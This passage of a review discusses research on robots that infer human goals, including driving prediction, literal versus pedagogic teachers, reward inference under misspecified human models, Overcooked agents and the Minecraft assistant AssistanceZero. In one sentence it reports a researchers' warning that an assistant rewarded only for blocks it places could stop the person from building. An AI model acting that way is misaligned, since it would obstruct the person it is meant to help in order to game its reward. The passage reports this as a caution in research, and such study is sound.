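In the conference version, both kinds of robot earned less reward than with the original driver, especially when the alteration was large. The theory-of-mind robot did better than the black-box robot with every altered driver, including the panicking and myopic drivers, with whom a retrained black box would have been far ahead. The researchers suggest that the neural network coped less well with a change in the data because of its greater capacity, much as a complex model can overfit a narrow data set. Which robot does better with an unusual driver therefore depends on whether it can retrain.

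Theory of mind also tended to transfer better in the revision, but Choudhury and colleagues now gave a reason specific to the task. With the three slower drivers, merging in front earned even more than with the original driver, and the theory-of-mind robot's predictions kept leading it to merge. The black box predicted badly in the unfamiliar situations, so its robot drove badly. Theory of mind also did better with the aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. The blind-spot and lane-prediction drivers behaved so much like the original that both robots did as well as before.

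A robot that always merged would presumably have done well with the slower drivers, even without a model of the person. The results with those drivers are therefore weak evidence that the theory of mind itself transfers.

Recordings of real traffic provide better evidence. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compares a neural predictor with one that infers what drivers want and plans their actions accordingly. Both were tested on familiar traffic and under three kinds of change: roundabout exits absent from the training data, new maps, and noise in the observed positions. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions.

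| Change | Neural, before | Neural, after | Planning-based, before | Planning-based, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noise | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The neural predictor did better than the planning-based predictor on familiar traffic but much worse after every change. At the roundabout, it sometimes predicted a drastic turn toward the one exit in its training data. The planning-based predictor also made mistakes when its map was wrong or its list of features left out something people cared about, but its errors grew far less.

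This supports the claim that a theory of mind transfers better, with evidence from people whose behaviour wasn't designed to fit the theory. However, both predictors were fairly basic and were given the route each car would follow. Sun and colleagues also measured only predictions, and they caution that better predictions don't necessarily improve a robot's behaviour.

### Shah's forecast

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called effects like those in the 2019 results a major reason for the forecast that powerful AI systems will be modular at first, while data are relatively scarce, and will later be end-to-end, learning a whole task at once. Even then, modular systems might remain in use for harder tasks.

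The revision weakens the paper as evidence for the second half of the forecast. Theory of mind still did better with little data, but the black box no longer overtook it. This isn't much evidence against the forecast either, because the planner's short horizon partly explains why the black box fell short.

The paper tests Shah's view only indirectly, because the black-box robot that represents end-to-end systems in Shah's analogy still has a separate predictor and planner. The Apple policy trained by self-play has neither, so its success supports Shah's view more directly.

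## What the results mean for learning human values and for assistance games

The theory-of-mind robot that Choudhury and colleagues tested inferred the driver's reward only to predict what the driver would do. It pursued its own reward and had no reason to give drivers what they wanted. The results therefore show how useful a theory of mind is for navigating around people, which is only part of what a robot needs to help them.

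### From predicting a person to serving them

In an assistance game, the robot has to pursue the person's reward instead. The game consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)$, which give the chance of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of goals the person might have
- a reward $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$ that both players receive and that depends on the goal $\theta$
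- a distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over starting states and goals
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

The person knows $\theta$, while the robot sees only the states and actions so far. Both try to maximise the same expected total:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_{H,t},a_{R,t};\theta)\right]$$

After each action the person takes, the robot can update its beliefs about the goal by Bayes' rule:

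$$P(\theta\mid s,a_H)\propto \pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is a human model that gives the probability of each action *if the person has goal $\theta$*. The black-box learners in the driving experiments have no $\theta$. At best, such a learner finds the average over goals:

$$P(a_H\mid s)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid s)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$$

Different goals and habits can produce the same average behavior. Suppose a kitchen robot has watched many people make one hot drink each, and predicts that half of people will make tea and half coffee. Perhaps half want tea and half want coffee, or perhaps nobody cares and they all choose at random. In the first case a helpful robot should wait to see what the person reaches for, and in the second it should make whichever drink is quicker. More data of this kind would make the prediction more precise, but the robot still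 couldn't tell which case it is in.

A theory-of-mind learner infers a reward, parameterized by $\theta$, so it could in principle pursue that reward. But a reward that predicts the person's behavior well may still not be accurate enough to act on.

### When better predictions give worse inferences

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. A *literal* person only pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* person also chooses actions that will show the robot what the goal is. For example, someone who doesn't mind the robot walking on the grass might cross the lawn to make this clear, even though the path is just as quick. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

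Let $H_0$ and $R_0$ be the literal person and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ the pedagogic ones, and $U$ the payoff they share. Milli and Dragan proved that

$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1)$$

Each step changes one player. The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. The second holds because, by definition, the pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does. The third holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. So if the robot is going to be wrong about the person, being literal is safer.

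They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, recorded in an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition people were asked only to score points, and in the other they also earned a bonus that depended on what a learner could do after watching them.

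As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that people varied. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulation, however, this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. People must therefore also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

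Giving the pedagogic robot a human model that predicted the teachers much better didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example. There are two equally likely goals, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and three possible actions. The data contain nine observations, and two models assign these probabilities:

| Goal and action | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
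| $\theta_1$, $x_1$ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| $\theta_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $\theta_2$, $x_2$ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $\theta_2$, $x_3$ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the actions better. It assigns the whole data set a probability of $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$, which is four times Model 2's $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$.

To infer the goals, the robot reasons backward from the actions. Both models identify the goal with certainty after $x_1$ or $x_3$, so only the three observations of $x_2$ matter. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after $x_2$, while Model 2 gives $\theta_1$ 1/3 and $\theta_2$ 2/3. The probabilities they assign to the true goals are therefore

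$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=\tfrac18\approx0.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=\tfrac{4}{27}\approx0.148$$

The worse predictor is better at inferring goals. (In the paper, the second expression has an exponent of 3, which gives 8/81 and would reverse the result. This appears to be a slip, since $\theta_2$ occurs with $x_2$ only twice.) Model 1 is worse at inferring goals because $x_2$ is uninformative under it. Its advantage in prediction comes from $x_3$, which reveals the goal under either model, so that advantage doesn't help it infer goals. The difference is small and the example contrived, but it proves that ranking human models by how well they predict can give the wrong order for inferring goals.

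### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of people will be perfect, so learning values from behaviour would look hopeless if tiny mistakes in the model could ruin the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like steering angles. For any data set and any assumed human model, there could be a person who behaves as closely to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but whose reward the robot still gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest error possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities for the actions in the data and almost nothing else. A real person is unlikely to deviate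 from a model on just those actions.

The encouraging result rules out such constructions by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downward everywhere by at least some amount $c$, so it has a single peak. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes even more rewarding. Under this assumption,

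$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the reward that the robot would infer with the correct human model, which Hong and colleagues take to be the true one, and $\tilde\theta$ is the reward it infers with the assumed model. On the right is the average divergence between the person's true behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$, over the states the person visits. If $c$ is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit.

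The theorem doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's example, because it only limits how large the error can be. A better model lowers that limit, but the actual error may still rise. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and they point out that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss of performance. Still, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in their experiments with simulated biases and with human data, which is reasonable evidence that the worst case is rare.

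Large, systematic errors in a robot's model of a person can leave it with worse beliefs about their rewards than it had before seeing any behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this by simulating people with various biases and having a robot infer their rewards. The error came from the usual assumption that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a large one. The robot concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one.

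With the right model, however, a bias can reveal more about what someone wants. In one driving test, a merging driver had one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same way with all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. This gave the robot about as much information as narrowing the four possible rewards to two. Chan and colleagues also found that a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that used the noisily rational model. A designer who knows that people are short-sighted may therefore get much of the benefit without measuring how short-sighted each person is.

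### Does the robot need a human model at all?

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) cite the driving study and ask this more basic question in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup, and both earn points for every serving. Some agents learned through self-play or by playing with other agents. Others learned, using PPO, to play with a simple model that imitated people. For each kitchen layout, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained this model on about half of them.

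The agents trained without human data did very well with one another but much worse with a separate imitation model that stood in for a person. In one kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. Mistakes like this do more harm in cooperation than in competition, where an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat.

With 60 real players, the agents trained on the human model did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The imitation model was less useful for planning, since an agent that planned with it got stuck in loops when its partner behaved differently from the model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding a theory of mind could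 help such models handle unfamiliar situations.

These agents could manage with only a predictor because they knew from the start that everyone's goal was to serve soup. A robot in an assistance game doesn't start out knowing the person's goal.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger assistance game than earlier work did. In a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

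To train an assistant, the researchers needed a model to stand in for the person, and they compared eight models of three kinds. Two *reward-based* models learned to build the house as efficiently as possible, roughly as a theory of mind would assume a person does. Three *imitation* models learned to copy recordings of five people, who built alone in nine sessions and with a human assistant in nine others. Three *hybrid* models used an imitation model to suggest likely actions, then searched ahead for ones that would also earn reward.

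The table shows both reward-based models, along with the imitation and hybrid models trained on all 18 sessions. Cross-entropy here measures how badly a model predicts what real people do when building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 min | After 20 min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
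| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Hybrid | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models built far faster than people and predicted their actions very badly. In the driving experiments, the basic simulated driver planned as the theory of mind assumed, so the assumption looked better there than it does here. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it built too slowly. The hybrid predicted single actions slightly less well but built at about the speed of real people.

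Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the other models. The hybrids produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-based models produced the worst. The best predictor was again not the most useful model for training, though very bad predictors also produced bad assistants.

The hybrid resembles the method Choudhury and colleagues hoped for at the end of their 2020 revision, which would rely on a theory of mind when data are scarce and become more flexible when data are plentiful. But the hybrid doesn't become more flexible as data accumulate. Its designers set the balance with a single number, chosen so that the model would predict people fairly well and build at a human pace.

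All the human models, including the imitation models, were given the plan of the house. They learned what people do for a given goal, so they had the link between goals and behaviour that the driving black boxes lacked. The researchers could supply this link because they had assigned the goals. Recordings of ordinary life rarely include what each person wanted.

One comparison comes close to testing what happens without the link. The researchers used the imitation model to generate 10,000 building sessions, removed the plan from the records, and trained a network to predict the next action. This network served as an assistant, acting when it was confident of what the person would do next. It built 2.3% of the house and saved a simulated person 5 of the 245 actions they needed when building alone. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved 66 actions. AssistanceZero had also practiced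 working with a partner, so removing the plan may not account for the whole difference.

AssistanceZero trains one network to predict the goal, the person's next action, and the assistant's own choices, and the assistant uses these predictions to search ahead during training. PPO has to learn what the person wants and how to help at the same time, from a noisy reward that also depends on what the person does. With an imitation model standing in for the person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. To reach 7%, the researchers had to reward PPO only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

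Sixteen people also built a house alone and with each of three assistants. With AssistanceZero they needed significantly fewer actions than alone, and they rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness. An expert human assistant scored 4.0, and a network trained to imitate such an expert scored 1.7. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. These results are good evidence that a robot can infer and pursue a hidden goal with real people, at least when it has trained on many similar goals.

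### What two papers from 2026 assume about people

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* returns to pedagogic people and argues that literal robots can be impossible to correct. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal person who wants A always places a block at the side, but one who wants B is equally happy with either position. If the robot starts with a belief $b$ that the goal is A and sees a block go at the side, its new belief is

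$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot builds B. The person can't get it to build A, no matter how rational the robot assumes they are. A pedagogic robot instead assumes that someone who wanted B would have placed a block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side as a clear sign of A.

Working through all four pairs with $b=0.2$ gives these chances of finishing the right shape:

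| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

This matches the order that Milli and Dragan proved. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers their concern by arguing that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The pedagogic robot does respond more in this example, but when a literal person wants B, their choice is random, so the robot builds the wrong shape half the time. The method assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational and anticipates how a literal robot would interpret each action. The paper tests it only on this block-building example, without human participants.

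Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider a person and an assistant who play many rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round, though not in response to earlier play. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. Checking every pair of policies to find the best one would be impractical, because with ten preferences and ten actions for each player there are $10^{20}$ pairs.

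Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that in the long run earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Halving the average shortfall per round below this 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand.

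The assistant in this game doesn't need a theory of mind, or even to predict the person, because it learns from the reward it sees after each round. In practice, a robot often can't observe how satisfied someone is. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm that plans for both players and carries out the human's part. People adapt to the agents they work with, as the Overcooked players did, but probably not in this way, and the guarantee doesn't cover people who learn differently.
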